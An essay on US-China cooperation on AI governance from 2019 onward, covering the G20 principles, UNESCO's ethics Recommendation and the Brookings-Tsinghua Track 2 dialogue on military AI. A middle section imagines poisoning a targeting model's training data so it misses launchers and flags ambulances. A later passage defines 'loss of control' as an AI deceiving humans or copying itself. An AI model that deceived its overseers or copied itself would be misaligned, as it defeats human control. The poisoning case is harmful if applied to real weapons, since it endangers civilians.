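The hosts kept the argument over trade out of the AI text and described it in a separate chairs' statement, which appears in Ibaraki Prefecture's record of the meeting (2020). They wrote that many ministers had "serious concerns about the current tensions surrounding trade". A chairs' statement gives the hosts' own assessment of a discussion, so the Americans and the Chinese did not have to agree on how to describe their dispute. At the leaders' summit that followed in Osaka on 28 and 29 June, Prime Minister Shinzo Abe steered members towards what they had in common, according to the *G20 Osaka Summit (Summary of Outcome)* from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. As the host, Japan had reason to describe the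 summit this way, but the G20 leaders did "welcome the non-binding G20 AI Principles" in their declaration.

China was also moving in the same direction at home. Its expert committee on AI governance published eight principles, which also cover fairness and privacy, on 17 June 2019. That was eight days after the Tsukuba meeting, so the committee must have been drafting them during the G20 talks.

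The phrase "human rights and democratic values" stayed in, though one would expect China to resist it. China's constitution has contained a clause on human rights since 2004, and the Communist Party lists democracy among its "core socialist values", so Chinese officials could sign and go on using both terms in the Party's sense.

China may also have had a positive reason to sign. *Shaping AI's Future?*, an academic study of China's role in global AI governance, traces Chinese interest in the subject to the need for rules at home and a wish to set international norms instead of just following them. Hardly any rules for AI existed yet, whereas other countries had written the rules for finance decades earlier. The study also found that the OECD, where China had no vote, was gaining influence over AI norms. China was an equal member of the G20, so it had an interest in strengthening the G20's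 role.

### The meeting Xi proposed

Xi tried to build on the principles the following year. In a video address to the G20 summit on 21 November 2020, he proposed a meeting on AI "in due course" to advance the G20 AI Principles and guide the technology's development worldwide (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, *Xi Jinping Attends Session I of 15th G20 Leaders' Summit*, 2020). The proposal deserves more attention than it usually gets because the meeting would have been official and included the United States.

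The meeting does not seem to have taken place. When China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, addressed his G20 counterparts seven months later, he gave AI one sentence, about weak links in rule-making, and did not mention Xi's idea (*Promote Solidarity and Cooperation In Pursuit of Multilateralism*, Wang, 2021). Xi did not return to it at the next summit either. *Xi Jinping Attends Session I of the 16th G20 Leaders' Summit* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2021) reports that he proposed an international forum on supply chains. He also warned against "exclusive blocs" in technology.

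Later histories do not mention such a meeting. The G20 Research Group at the University of Toronto checks whether members keep their promises, and its *2023 G20 New Delhi Summit Final Compliance Report* (Raina and Batra 2024) reviews the G20's work on AI summit by summit. The report mentions a 2020 G20 dialogue on AI and the pandemic, but ministers had attended it by July, four months before Xi spoke.

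The nearest thing to it was Tsinghua University's first International AI Cooperation and Governance Forum, held in Beijing on 19 December 2020, four weeks after the speech, with support from the UN Development Programme (UNDP, 2020). About 70 guests came from governments, international organisations, universities and companies. According to Tsinghua University's *International AI Cooperation and Governance Forum 2020*, the organisers released a white paper during the 2021 G20 summit, which suggests that they had the G20 in mind. But the forum was an academic event, and nobody there was negotiating for the G20.

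The meeting Xi proposed never took place, but there is no sign that the United States turned the proposal down. Xi named no date, host or agenda. Italy and Indonesia, which chaired the G20 in the next two years, had their own priorities, and China's leaders stopped mentioning the idea in their main G20 speeches within a year. On this evidence, the Chinese government did not want the meeting badly enough to pursue it.

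### The UNESCO Recommendation

The UNESCO text is much longer and more demanding. UNESCO's members decided in November 2019 to prepare it, and in March 2020 its director-general appointed 24 independent experts to write a draft. One was Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who also sat on the Chinese government's AI governance committee, according to GESDA, a science foundation in Geneva. (He is not the Zeng who wrote about securitization.) China therefore had an expert involved from the first draft, although he served as an individual.

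Governments then went through the draft line by line. According to UNESCO's *Final Report by the Rapporteur of the Intergovernmental Meeting of Experts* (2021), 48 member states sent written comments, and experts from 102 member states took part in two formal sessions, in April and June 2021. Between the sessions, they spent more than 40 hours over 12 days on over 300 proposed amendments. Some of the negotiation was about politics. Iran wanted a reference to "unilateral coercive measures", UN language for sanctions that one country imposes by itself. Most delegates thought the subject lay outside UNESCO's mandate, and Iran had to settle for the words "including through multilateralism". China had an obvious reason to sympathise, since its companies were on American blacklists, but the rapporteur named only Iran.

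The finished Recommendation contains four values, ten principles and eleven policy areas. It is broader than the G20 principles, with chapters on education, gender, culture and the environment, and it is firmer about human control. It says that, as a rule, people should not hand life-and-death decisions to AI systems, and governments should not give AI systems legal personality. Japan wanted to keep the question of legal personality open, but most members did not.

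The best-known provision, in the section on proportionality, is that nobody should use AI systems for social scoring or mass surveillance. Social scoring means rating people's general trustworthiness from their behaviour and then rewarding or punishing them. Many Western readers thought the provision was aimed at China, because of the Chinese government's cameras in Xinjiang and its "social credit" system. That system is mostly a patchwork of blacklists and local schemes, many of which cover companies, and it uses little AI.

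China adopted the surveillance clause along with everyone else. The rapporteur recorded objections from states that asked for this, mainly Russia and Iran but also Britain, Singapore, Japan, Poland and Morocco. China is not on the list, and none of the recorded objections concerned the surveillance clause. China may still have raised difficulties, since the rapporteur elsewhere mentioned "some Member States" without naming them. It may also have found the clause easy to accept, because the Recommendation does not define mass surveillance and a government can therefore describe its cameras as ordinary policing.

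Two other parts were meant to put the text into practice. Under the text, governments should introduce impact assessments, which examine how an AI system might affect human rights, jobs and vulnerable groups, and then act on the findings. UNESCO was to develop one method for these assessments and another for judging whether a country has the laws and institutions to manage AI. Russia wanted both methods to be available only on request. Members had already limited UNESCO's help to "interested Member States", so a government that does not want UNESCO's scrutiny does not have to invite it.

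The other part is reporting. Under UNESCO's constitution, a member must put every recommendation before its own authorities, normally within a year, and report to UNESCO on what it has done. It may ignore the advice but must still report. Russia objected that there was too much emphasis on evaluation. It failed to get the section cut but got the words "on a voluntary basis" into the preamble. UNESCO has no penalty for thin or flattering reports.

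### The United States was not one of the 193

The United States was not among the 193 UNESCO member states that adopted the Recommendation, because it had left the organization at the end of 2018. Its representatives attended the 2021 drafting sessions as non-member observers, who could comment but had no say in the decision. News reports and official speeches often say that "all 193 member states" adopted the text, which is accurate but often taken to mean every country, or at least every major power.

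The United States left UNESCO after a dispute over Palestinian membership, for reasons that had nothing to do with AI and very little to do with China. UNESCO admitted Palestine as a member in 2011. American laws from the 1990s forbid the government to fund a UN agency that does this, so the United States stopped paying its dues, which had been more than a fifth of the budget, and lost its vote in 2013. When the Trump administration announced the withdrawal in October 2017, it cited the mounting debt, the need for reform and what it called anti-Israel bias. Israel left at the same time.

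China was part of the reason the United States returned to UNESCO. The Biden administration argued that US absence let China shape the agency's work, including its AI standards, and Congress agreed to let US payments resume. The United States rejoined in July 2023. Two years later, the second Trump administration announced that the country would leave again at the end of December 2026. It objected to what it saw as a divisive social agenda, to UNESCO's focus on the UN's development goals, and again to Palestine's membership.

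The United States left UNESCO because of a dispute about Palestine, and rivalry with China helped to bring it back. The Recommendation is therefore not a good example of rivalry crowding out cooperation.

### Few arrangements had both countries

The Global Partnership on AI was the other main intergovernmental arrangement of the period. It grew out of a 2018 proposal by Canada and France for an international panel on AI, and it brought experts together to work on joint projects on topics such as responsible AI and the future of work. The United States was at first the only G7 country to stay out, because the Trump administration feared the group would lead to heavy regulation. The administration changed its mind in May 2020. Michael Kratsios, the White House's chief technology officer, explained that democracies needed to stand together against China's use of technology for surveillance and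 control. The partnership started work the next month with 15 founding members, which did not include China.

| Arrangement | Work on AI | United States | China |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| G20 | AI Principles, June 2019 | Member | Member |
| OECD | Recommendation on AI, May 2019 | Member | Not a member |
| UNESCO | Recommendation on AI ethics, November 2021 | Outside from the end of 2018 to July 2023 | Member |
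| Global Partnership on AI | Expert projects, from June 2020 | Founding member | Not a member |

Of these four, only the G20 had both the United States and China as members while it was working on its text. Both countries also took part in the UN weapons talks in Geneva, which produced 11 guiding principles. *Shaping AI's Future?* lists bodies that worked on AI but did not include China, such as the G7 and the Council of Europe.

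The Global Partnership is the clearest case of rivalry affecting which countries took part. Rivalry made the United States more willing to cooperate on AI with everyone except China. Yet the founders built the partnership around the OECD's principles, which China had accepted in their G20 form a year earlier.

### Were the texts cheap to sign?

Sceptics say that China's support matters little, because a government loses nothing by signing a vague text that nobody enforces. A policy brief for the G20's network of think tanks, published by the Global Solutions Initiative (2022), argues that words like "fairness" and "security" mean different things in different political systems, so agreement that they are important can "hide the sources of political and ethical conflict". Vaguer principles are also harder to act on.

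The G20's record supports this. After the ministers endorsed the principles, the main follow-up was an OECD (2020) catalogue of examples of members' national policies. In 2023 G20 leaders promised to "further discussions on international governance for AI". When Raina and Batra scored the members on this promise, all 20 got full marks, including China, Russia and the United States. A member only had to do something to promote cooperation and something to further discussion, and verbal support could count. Because the promise was so easy to keep, we can learn little from it about the governments that made it.

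A more recent case supports the same conclusion. In September 2026 the United States hosted G20 ministers in North Carolina, where they agreed on the "Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies", according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement* (2026). These principles are also non-binding. The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026) reports that they call on countries to regulate AI sector by sector and avoid creating new bodies to govern it. China joined the consensus, although its vice commerce minister, Jiang Chenghua, had argued at the meeting for a leading UN role in setting standards, as the Chinese financial news outlet Yicai (2026) reported. Nine days later a Chinese state website ran an article by Shen (2026) with a headline that roughly means "The 'Carolina Principles' hide America's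 selfish calculations". One article on a state website is not a formal statement of policy, but it is hard to imagine it appearing there if Beijing had felt bound by the deal.

What China did at home after 2019 is a better test of its support, and it did a good deal. *Shaping AI's Future?* lists a Civil Code with privacy protections (2020), a Data Security Law and a Personal Information Protection Law (both 2021), and ethical norms for AI from a government committee (2021). Some of this closely matches the texts China had signed. Under the Personal Information Protection Law, people can ask a company to explain an automated decision that significantly affects them, and can refuse a decision made solely by a machine. In March 2022 China began requiring companies to tell users about recommendation algorithms, the software that chooses what people see online, and to let them switch off personalised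 recommendations. These rules are binding, and the United States had no comparable federal law in 2022.

But China would very likely have passed most of these laws without the G20 principles. Its State Council's 2017 AI plan, published two years before the Tsukuba meeting, called for the first ethical norms by 2020 and the first laws by 2025. The study found that Chinese regulators were borrowing heavily from Europe and other leaders in AI, and the Chinese public was angry about leaks of personal data.

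All this activity left the state itself largely unrestricted. Chinese rules mainly govern how companies use data, while European law also restricts governments. The study attributes this difference to the Chinese assumption that collective interests, as the state defines them, come before individual rights when the two conflict. Under the Cyber Security Law of 2016, for example, the state can access data that affects national security or the public interest. There is also no sign that the UNESCO clause on mass surveillance led China to reduce its own surveillance. In August 2022, nine months after China adopted the UNESCO text, the UN's human rights office published a report that described extensive surveillance of Uyghurs in Xinjiang.

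The sceptics are therefore right about the clauses that would have required the Chinese government to give something up. It did act on the parts that matched its existing aims of controlling its technology companies and calming public worries about privacy, though mostly for its own reasons. The United States also gave up little by supporting such principles. The Trump administration backed the OECD and G20 principles in 2019, and by January 2020 it was drafting guidance to steer federal agencies away from rules that would needlessly hold back AI.

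### The uses of shared wording

Defenders of such texts reply that agreed wording is useful later, even if nobody obeys it at first. Diplomats drafting a new text usually look for language the other side has already accepted, because a government finds it awkward to reject wording it once endorsed.

International texts on AI built on earlier ones. The G20 took its AI principles from the OECD almost unchanged. UNESCO's experts worked from both sets of principles, which the UNESCO rapporteur's report lists among the documents behind the Recommendation. G20 leaders returned to the 2019 principles at their summits in 2020, 2021 and 2023, and diplomats negotiating the UN resolutions on AI in 2024 could draw on all these texts.

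Chinese officials used the wording too. In December 2021 Wang Yongqing, a vice-chairman of China's top political advisory body, said the country's approach to AI was in line with the spirit of the UN and the G20, China Daily reported. In November 2022 China issued a position paper on the ethics of AI. A commentary in China Daily's Hong Kong edition (2022) called the paper's values "consistent with" UNESCO's and quoted the idea that AI should stay under "meaningful human control". These statements could be no more than public relations, but other governments can quote them when China's conduct falls short.

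The Bennett School of Public Policy (2025) at Cambridge reports that Japan's 2019 wording about the benefits and challenges of AI became standard across G20 documents. It also argues that the 2020 pandemic "validated cooperation", since members reaffirmed their commitments that year. These documents are weaker evidence of goodwill than they seem, because G20 texts need every member's consent, so the United States or China could have struck out any sentence that treated it as a threat. The documents would have been polite however the two governments felt about each other. Still, both kept agreeing to them while their relations got worse.

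The wording was useful for only some subjects, because the G20 principles and the UNESCO Recommendation are mainly about civilian AI: jobs, privacy, bias, and the safety of products and services. When some states tried to add more about peace, security and stability to UNESCO's text, most delegates replied that it already covered those subjects well enough. Neither document included a procedure for an American officer worried about a malfunctioning Chinese drone to contact anyone in Beijing.

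The negotiations also gave a few people experience they later used elsewhere. Yi Zeng, who had helped write UNESCO's first draft, became China's nominee to the advisory panel for an international scientific report on AI safety, according to the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety expert advisory panel members*. Thirty countries, including the United States, had seats on that panel.

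## What did unofficial dialogues achieve?

The G20 and UNESCO texts barely addressed military AI, and the Chinese military would not discuss its risks with the Pentagon. From October 2019, however, American and Chinese experts discussed military AI in private. The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) in Beijing ran the main series, a Track 2 dialogue that met six times by April 2022. The experts agreed on some general principles and learned much about each other's thinking, but they did not get their governments to start official talks in those years.

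### How the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue began

The idea for the talks came out of a session on AI and its governance that CISS held at the World Peace Forum in Beijing on 9 July 2019, with Fu Ying, the former vice foreign minister, as moderator. Xiao Qian, the centre's deputy director, recalls that people from Brookings then asked Fu whether the two institutions could hold a dialogue on AI and national security. Xiao gave this account at a 2025 webinar where several participants described how the talks had worked. Brookings published the transcript as *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations between the United States and China?* (2025).

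Chris Meserole, who helped start the dialogue at Brookings, said there that AI had been improving fast and that people in both capitals were talking about an arms race. The organisers feared that without contact, each country would misread the other's military programmes. They began with only two countries because, in Meserole's view, the rules against the spread of nuclear weapons had also started between two rivals and reached other countries later.

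Two private organisations paid for the talks: the Berggruen Institute, a think tank in Los Angeles, and the Minderoo Foundation, a charity founded by the Australian mining billionaire Andrew Forrest. John Allen, then president of Brookings, led the American side, and Fu led the Chinese side. Li Bin, a Tsinghua professor, ran the research team under Fu. *The Second Session of “China-US AI Security Dialogue” Held in Munich* (Huang, 2020) lists the team's members, including the head of an arms control association, a specialist in how people interact with computers, and two engineers from China Electronics Technology Group, a state-owned company that makes military electronics.

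| Round | Date | Place | Main business |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 23 October 2019 | Beijing | First discussions, in small groups |
| 2 | 14 February 2020 | Munich | Off-limits areas, human supervision, training data, norms |
| 3 | 26–27 October 2020 | Online | The same subjects, plus crisis management |
| 4 | 20 April 2021 | Online | CISS's later summaries give only the date |
| 5 | 30 October 2021 | Online | Key terms and five escalation scenarios |
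| 6 | 7 April 2022 | Online | Autonomous weapons, confidence-building measures, testing |

CISS later gave the date of the third round as 31 October 2020, but that must be a mistake, because CISS (2020) published its first notice of the meeting on 30 October.

Fu and Allen wrote in December 2020 that the teams had agreed to keep the discussions and findings confidential until then. But the day after the Munich meeting, CISS posted a notice on its website listing the subjects, the main points of agreement and the names of the Chinese team. Anyone who followed the centre's work, including officials in either government, could have known about the talks. The teams withheld the details and who had argued for what.

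### The four subjects

The two leaders published their essays together in Noema, the Berggruen Institute's magazine, on 17 December 2020. Allen set out the four subjects as questions:

- **Off-limits targets.** Should there be targets that AI weapons may not attack, or places where nobody may use them?
- **Proportionality and human oversight.** How can countries keep such weapons from escalating a conflict that neither side wants to escalate?
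- **Off-limits data.** Are there data that nobody should use to train a weapon, and should countries agree not to corrupt each other's?
- **Norm-building.** What part should the United States and China play in writing international rules?

"Proportionality" can mean two things in law. In the conduct of war, it forbids an attack that would cause excessive harm to civilians relative to the military gain. In the law of self-defence, it means that a country's response should be in keeping with the attack it suffered. Fu used the word mainly in the second sense, and Li Bin used it in both. An AI weapon could break the first rule by killing too many civilians in one strike, or the second by answering a minor incident with a barrage.

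The Chinese team made the most specific proposal, which was to grade weapons by how autonomous they are. Fu gave five possible grades, similar to the levels engineers use for self-driving cars: semi-automated, partially automated, conditionally automated, highly automated and fully automated. If countries agreed on the grades, they could set a different rule for each, such as requiring a person to approve every shot by weapons above a certain grade. The scheme would also have covered many weapons left out of the definition China's diplomats proposed in Geneva in 2018, which included only machines that nobody could stop. But Fu did not explain where one grade ends and the next begins, and a weapon that steers itself entirely but leaves the decision to fire to a person could be hard to grade. Allen did not mention the proposal in his essay, so the American team may not have taken it up.

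At a public session on 18 December 2020, Chinese experts described another idea, a "traffic light" rule for data collection (CISS 2020). It would bar AI weapons from attacking civilian targets and limit them to fully identified military targets.

### An example: poisoned data

On the third subject, the least familiar of the four, Allen asked whether countries should agree not to corrupt the data used to train a rival's weapons. Corrupted data could cause the weapons to identify civilian targets as military "or vice versa".

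Suppose an army trains a program to find mobile missile launchers in drone footage. Its engineers supply thousands of pictures labelled "launcher" or "civilian", and the program learns which features go with which label. A rival's hackers break in and relabel pictures of one type of the rival's launchers as "civilian", so that the program will overlook them. To hide the change, they also relabel a similar number of ambulance pictures as "launcher", which keeps the totals about the same. The engineers then test the program on pictures from the same collection, and it scores well because the test pictures have the same false labels.

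In a war, the program reports a launcher outside a hospital. An officer has to approve the strike, as both teams thought a human should, but she has only seconds and relies on the program to identify the target. The strike kills patients. The army that fired cannot easily tell whether its program failed by accident or a rival sabotaged it. The country that was hit sees only an attack on a hospital and may retaliate.

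Human oversight alone does not solve this problem, because the officer is using the corrupted information. The army can guard its data more carefully, and Fu recommended standards for collecting, labelling and checking data, which any country can adopt without an agreement. But the hackers also endangered their own civilians, probably unintentionally. Both countries would therefore gain if neither corrupted the other's data, although each would be tempted to keep doing so to hide its own launchers.

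The weakness of such a rule is that it would be hard to verify. Hackers work in secret, and a government that complained would have to reveal that someone had broken into its weapons data. Neither leader reported that the teams had agreed on a ban. After the third round, CISS recorded only a widespread feeling that some restrictions were necessary.

### What the two teams agreed

Allen reported that both teams had affirmed that AI weapons should operate under appropriate human oversight or control and comply with international law, in particular with proportionality and with distinction, the rule that attackers must tell civilians from combatants. They also affirmed that the two sides should hold more talks.

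The first two points were not new, since the American and Chinese governments had accepted much the same principles in the 2019 UN talks on autonomous weapons. The teams had also agreed on most of this early, since Huang's notice of the February 2020 meeting already records agreement on human supervision and the need for international rules. At the third round, they agreed that the two countries should set up a mechanism for managing crises that involve AI. That would have been a real confidence-building measure, but neither leader set one out in the December essays.

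Fu went further than Allen in places. She wrote that countries should prohibit decision aids that are "not cognizant of responsibility or risk". Read literally, this would rule out every AI system of the time. Allen put more weight on testing and on research into AI whose workings people can explain. Both worried that AI decision aids fail in unexpected ways and could speed up a conflict.

The talks may have been more useful for what the two sides learned about each other. Before the early rounds, each team wrote memos on how it thought AI systems fail. Meserole considered the memos among the dialogue's most valuable products. If American officers believe that their Chinese counterparts do not understand the dangers, they will expect China to rush unsafe weapons into service and may feel they have to do the same. A memo from Chinese experts that describes the dangers accurately weakens the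 case for rushing, but only for people who have read or heard about it, and the teams did not publish the memos.

Fu wanted a more permanent arrangement. At the public session in December 2020, she cited the example of the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War had met since 1957 to discuss nuclear weapons. She suggested a committee on AI made up of researchers, officials and policy specialists, and the South China Morning Post quoted her as calling this "very necessary and urgent".

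### The dialogue in 2021 and 2022

The dialogue became more technical in its second and third years. It also moved closer to the Chinese military. By the fifth round, in October 2021, Zhu Qichao had replaced Li Bin as Chinese project lead. Zhu was deputy director of a strategic studies institute at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology. Ryan Hass of Brookings led the American project. At the sixth round, Liu Chong of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations moderated one session. That think tank is affiliated with China's Ministry of State Security.

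These appointments complicate Gregory Allen's account of the PLA refusing to put AI risk on the agenda of official talks. A scholar from a PLA university was discussing the same subject with Americans, and it is hard to believe he did so without permission. The PLA was apparently willing to let its experts talk about AI and war as long as nobody spoke on its behalf. The dialogue is also hard to classify as Track 2 or Track 1.5, because staff at a military university are not independent academics in the Western sense.

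CISS reports that at the fifth round the experts compared definitions and worked through five invented cases in which AI might escalate a conflict. Jacquelyn Schneider, a specialist in war games at Stanford's Hoover Institution, designed many of the dialogue's scenarios. She took care not to reveal which country the malfunctioning system belonged to, so that nobody had to defend their own side. The teams took turns proposing cases, and she found that each side's choices showed what it feared most. When they met in person, Americans and Chinese played on the same team.

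Schneider's group included nuclear weapons in its first attempt at scenarios and was surprised that the participants could discuss them. The participants later reached a shared understanding that humans must make the final decision to use nuclear weapons, and they see this reflected in Biden and Xi's 2024 statement.

More than 30 people attended the sixth round, in April 2022. According to CISS (2022), they discussed how to test AI systems before use and what confidence-building measures might look like. They concluded that countries would have to agree on rules for autonomous weapons before they could discuss such measures. This was discouraging, because governments in Geneva had failed for years to agree on rules. It is also not obvious that countries must define an autonomous weapon before they can set up a hotline or warn each other about exercises.

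The dialogue outlasted China's suspension of official military talks in August 2022. It had reached its ninth round by February 2024 and its fourteenth by June 2026, according to Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*

### Two glossaries and a joint paper

The work on definitions eventually led to two published glossaries, one by each side. In September 2023 a working group was still planning a single joint glossary, CISS (2023) reported. CISS's *The China-U.S. Track II Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2024) records that the Chinese experts proposed 64 terms and the Americans 42, with 25 in common. The American glossary came out on 30 August 2024, and its editors added nine terms in March 2025 and one in January 2026, according to Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence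 terms* (2024).

The participants say they kept two separate glossaries because they did not want to water the definitions down until both sides could sign. The American glossary defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and attack targets on its own once switched on, even if an operator can still override it. China's 2018 definition in Geneva would exclude a weapon that an operator can override. An American and a Chinese diplomat could therefore both promise to restrict "autonomous weapons" while meaning quite different machines, and they might not notice without seeing the definitions side by side.

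Other differences are smaller. CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024) divides weapons into offensive and defensive, while the American text divides them into lethal and non-lethal. Later additions focused more on frontier risk. The Americans defined "loss of control" as a situation in which humans cannot direct or oversee an AI system, for example because it deceives them or copies itself. Neither glossary is official, and the American editors wrote that government policy would override their definitions.

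In November 2025, members of the two teams published a paper together. In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, Sisson divides an AI-powered military crisis into four phases: initiation, action, effect and response. In the hypothetical hospital case, the data corruption is the initiation, the strike is the action, the deaths are the effect and any retaliation is the response. If the retaliating army also uses AI weapons, those weapons may fail too, and the cycle starts again.

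Governments cannot guard against every cause of such a crisis at once, so Sisson, a member of the American team, compared three ways to rank them. The first is to multiply the probability of an event by the harm it would do, but nobody has the data to estimate the probability. The second is to count the foreseeable scenarios in which a given type of system could set off a crisis, but this omits unforeseen ones. The third is to start with the technology closest to deployment. Sisson found no reason to expect any of them to work better than the others.

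The other three contributors replied under their own names. Colin Kahl, a former under secretary of defense who headed the American delegation, pointed out that an outsider can hardly tell a drone that uses AI from one that does not, which would make an agreement to limit military AI very hard to check. So he preferred modest steps, such as notice of exercises with drone swarms and a way to confirm that a message on a crisis line is not an AI forgery. Sun Chenghao of CISS suggested keeping logs of system errors, and warned that "human control" can amount to a person approving what a machine has already decided. Xiao Qian argued that rebuilding basic trust was "the only viable path forward".

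After six years of talks, Kahl and Xiao still disagreed about whether confidence-building measures can come before trust. The format let each publish their view without having to agree on a common text.

### Other exchanges, 2019 to 2022

Nobody seems to have published a full count of the unofficial exchanges on AI in these years, but there were many, and they were not the first. *The U.S. and China Need Ground Rules for AI Dangers* (Center for a New American Security, 2022) dates expert discussions of AI risk between the two countries to 2014.

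The exchange with the most famous participants took place in Beijing on 21 November 2019. According to Fu's notes, the biographer Walter Isaacson chaired a session on "the AI challenge to humanity" with Fu, former secretary of state Henry Kissinger and former Google head Eric Schmidt. Fu later wrote that Kissinger, then 96, had asked to take part. In *As long as U.S. and China can cooperate and work together* (2025), Fu recalled telling them that humans could keep AI under control if the two countries cooperated, but that machines were more likely to "gain the upper hand" if countries used advanced AI against each other.

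Fu now describes the session as a roundtable on AI safety. It was part of the New Economy Forum, a gathering for business leaders that Bloomberg hosted with a Chinese think tank, so it was not a confidential Track 2 meeting, and the participants were not trying to draft anything. Still, it shows that senior figures from the two countries were discussing the loss of human control three years before ChatGPT. Schmidt was chairing the NSCAI at the time. He met Fu again at a public discussion in Munich in February 2020, where, according to CISS's *China And US Should Join Hands In AI Governance*, he was more worried about the errors of existing AI than about machines becoming self-aware.

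The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, held three roundtables in Beijing and Shanghai in January 2020. *The dangers of decoupling* (Mueller-Kaler, 2020) summarises them without attributing remarks, as the ground rules required. The Chinese participants included researchers close to the foreign ministry with experience in arms control. They thought confidence-building very important but expected arms control for AI to be difficult, because both militaries would want to keep their capabilities secret. Some suggested that Track 2 or Track 1.5 talks should replace government consultations if tensions continued.

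Several groups dealt with technology more broadly. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, an American non-profit, held the first round of a dialogue on the digital economy in Washington in March 2019, according to its consensus agreement, and the fourth online in November 2021. Unlike the Brookings group, it published agreed texts after the meetings. According to the Chinese text of the 2021 agreement, participants concentrated on semiconductors and business software and made recommendations to both governments. Georgetown University led a group of 12 American and Chinese experts on innovation and globalisation, which had met three times by October 2019, according to Brookings' *The U.S.-China Technology Relationship* (2019).

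Other dialogues included more countries. In May 2019 the US National Academies and Britain's Royal Society convened 45 AI experts from countries including the United States and China (National Academies, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2019). That October the researcher Lora Saalman spoke in Chinese at two security conferences in Beijing about how AI might raise the risk of nuclear war (EastWest Institute, *Dr. Saalman Speaks at 9th Beijing Xiangshan Forum in Beijing*). In December 2021 CISS and the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a mediation organisation in Geneva, held a session on AI and security with 11 experts from seven countries, including Russia and India (CISS, 2021).

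Long lists of meetings can make the dialogues look broader than they were. Fu, Schmidt and CISS staff appear repeatedly, and many of the events were conference sessions of an hour or two. Only the Brookings group is known to have kept the same two teams working on military AI for years.

### How such talks are meant to reach governments

R. David Edelman, a former White House official who now takes part in the Brookings dialogue, explained the theory behind unofficial dialogues in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026). Because the experts are outsiders, governments keep "total deniability" if an idea is badly received. Speaking from experience, Edelman said officials lack the time to sit through a hundred hours of dialogue or write 50 pages on every detail, so they rely on outsiders to do it.

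After a dialogue, participants can brief officials they know, and some have been officials themselves. Kahl had run policy at the Pentagon before leading the American delegation, and Hass had worked on China in the White House. On the Chinese side, the team that CISS listed in 2024 included two retired senior colonels and a researcher from the think tank linked to state security. Experts like these can probably get officials to read a memo. They also learn which officials on the other side matter and what those officials are likely to reject.

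There is little evidence that unofficial dialogues influenced either government before 2023. The clearest example is from March 2021, when the NSCAI cited Track 2 meetings in recommending official talks, but the two governments did not act on the recommendation in 2021 or 2022. In their published accounts from those years, participants did not identify a briefing that changed a policy in Washington or Beijing.

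### The case against, and the replies

Critics object first that people without authority cannot deliver anything. Allen conceded this in 2020, writing that the shared understandings were those of the experts and "not necessarily their respective governments". Edelman replies that Track 2 talks should offer better ideas, not better access. This is reasonable, but it lowers the standard, since an idea that no government adopts does nothing to prevent an accident. Xiao Qian argued that experts should do the research before governments were ready to talk, so that it would be available when they were. On that view, the work of 2019 to 2022 was preparation, and the end of 2022 was too early to judge it.

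Unofficial talks might even make official ones less likely. China could appear open to discussion and learn how American experts thought without committing the PLA to anything. The suggestion at the Atlantic Council's roundtables that Track 2 should stand in for government talks gives this worry some support. But the Pentagon's requests for official talks do not seem to have failed because an unofficial alternative existed, and Fu herself was publicly urging the governments to begin them.

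The organisers also pick the participants, who probably think dialogue is worthwhile since they chose to come. Their agreement may therefore be weak evidence of opinion in either military. Meserole credits dinners and conversations between sessions with building trust, and this trust helped the group keep going when it moved online during the pandemic. The few dozen participants could not pass that trust on to two defence ministries, though defenders of the dialogues have a point that hostile strangers would have achieved nothing.

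Talking also carries some risk. *Topics for Track IIs*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, warns that experts may spread knowledge of how to build dangerous systems or reveal what their country can do. The Brookings group reduced this risk by working largely with published definitions and invented scenarios, but this must also have limited what each side could learn about real weapons.

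The hardest objection to answer is that secrecy prevents outsiders from judging the results. The organisers defend discretion on the grounds that participants who expect to read their words in the newspaper will repeat official positions. Kahl and Hass wrote in *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, an April 2024 Brookings commentary, that discretion was also meant to help the two governments gain the confidence to talk directly. By October 2021 some of the experts themselves wanted to make more of the work public.

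Almost everything known about the talks therefore comes from people who ran them, attended them or paid for them. These people have reason to present the talks as a success, so their less flattering remarks deserve more weight. Xiao and Zhu wrote in *Opportunities in Dialogues Regarding AI* that discussions from 2019 to 2024 "progressed haltingly" because of the two countries' strategic differences. Xiao told the 2025 webinar that new American sanctions had made the meetings harder to hold, and that the group's achievements were "to some degree limited".

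## Did rivalry cause the gap, or would it have existed anyway?

Xiao Qian blamed the two countries' strategic differences for slow progress even in unofficial talks. Those differences may also explain the lack of official talks. But even two friendly governments might not have discussed AI risk in 2019, when few officials anywhere were working on it.

### How rivalry could stop officials from talking

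An official who proposes talks with a rival takes a political risk, because opponents at home can call the meeting a concession. If the rival does something provocative beforehand, the official has to explain why the meeting is still going ahead. Thorpe, writing for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, describes this problem in talks on protecting nuclear material from theft and sabotage. Official discussions can become "politically costly or infeasible" even when they have nothing to do with the underlying dispute. With official channels unavailable, the non-profit and two Chinese organisations ran an unofficial dialogue.

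A more public case came in February 2023, when Antony Blinken, by then secretary of state, postponed a trip to Beijing hours before he was due to leave because a Chinese balloon was drifting across the United States. Some Republicans in Congress had already called on him to cancel the trip.

Neither case involved AI. The Pentagon twice asked for talks on military AI despite the political risk. It kept the requests quiet, perhaps to avoid criticism at home, but Gregory Allen, who disclosed them, did not give that as the reason.

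Governments may also fear that sharing safety knowledge will strengthen a rival's military. An army that doubts its AI will hesitate to use it, so making the AI more reliable also helps the army deploy it. In a commentary that still favoured talks, CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, said that cooperation could prevent accidents but could also let competitors field military AI "more quickly and effectively".

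RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) gives technical examples of safety work that could also be misused. Developers train chatbots to behave better by having them produce answers that people rate highly, and a government could use the same method to make a chatbot repeat propaganda. Engineers build tests of whether an AI system can help hackers, and others could use those tests to train the system to do so.

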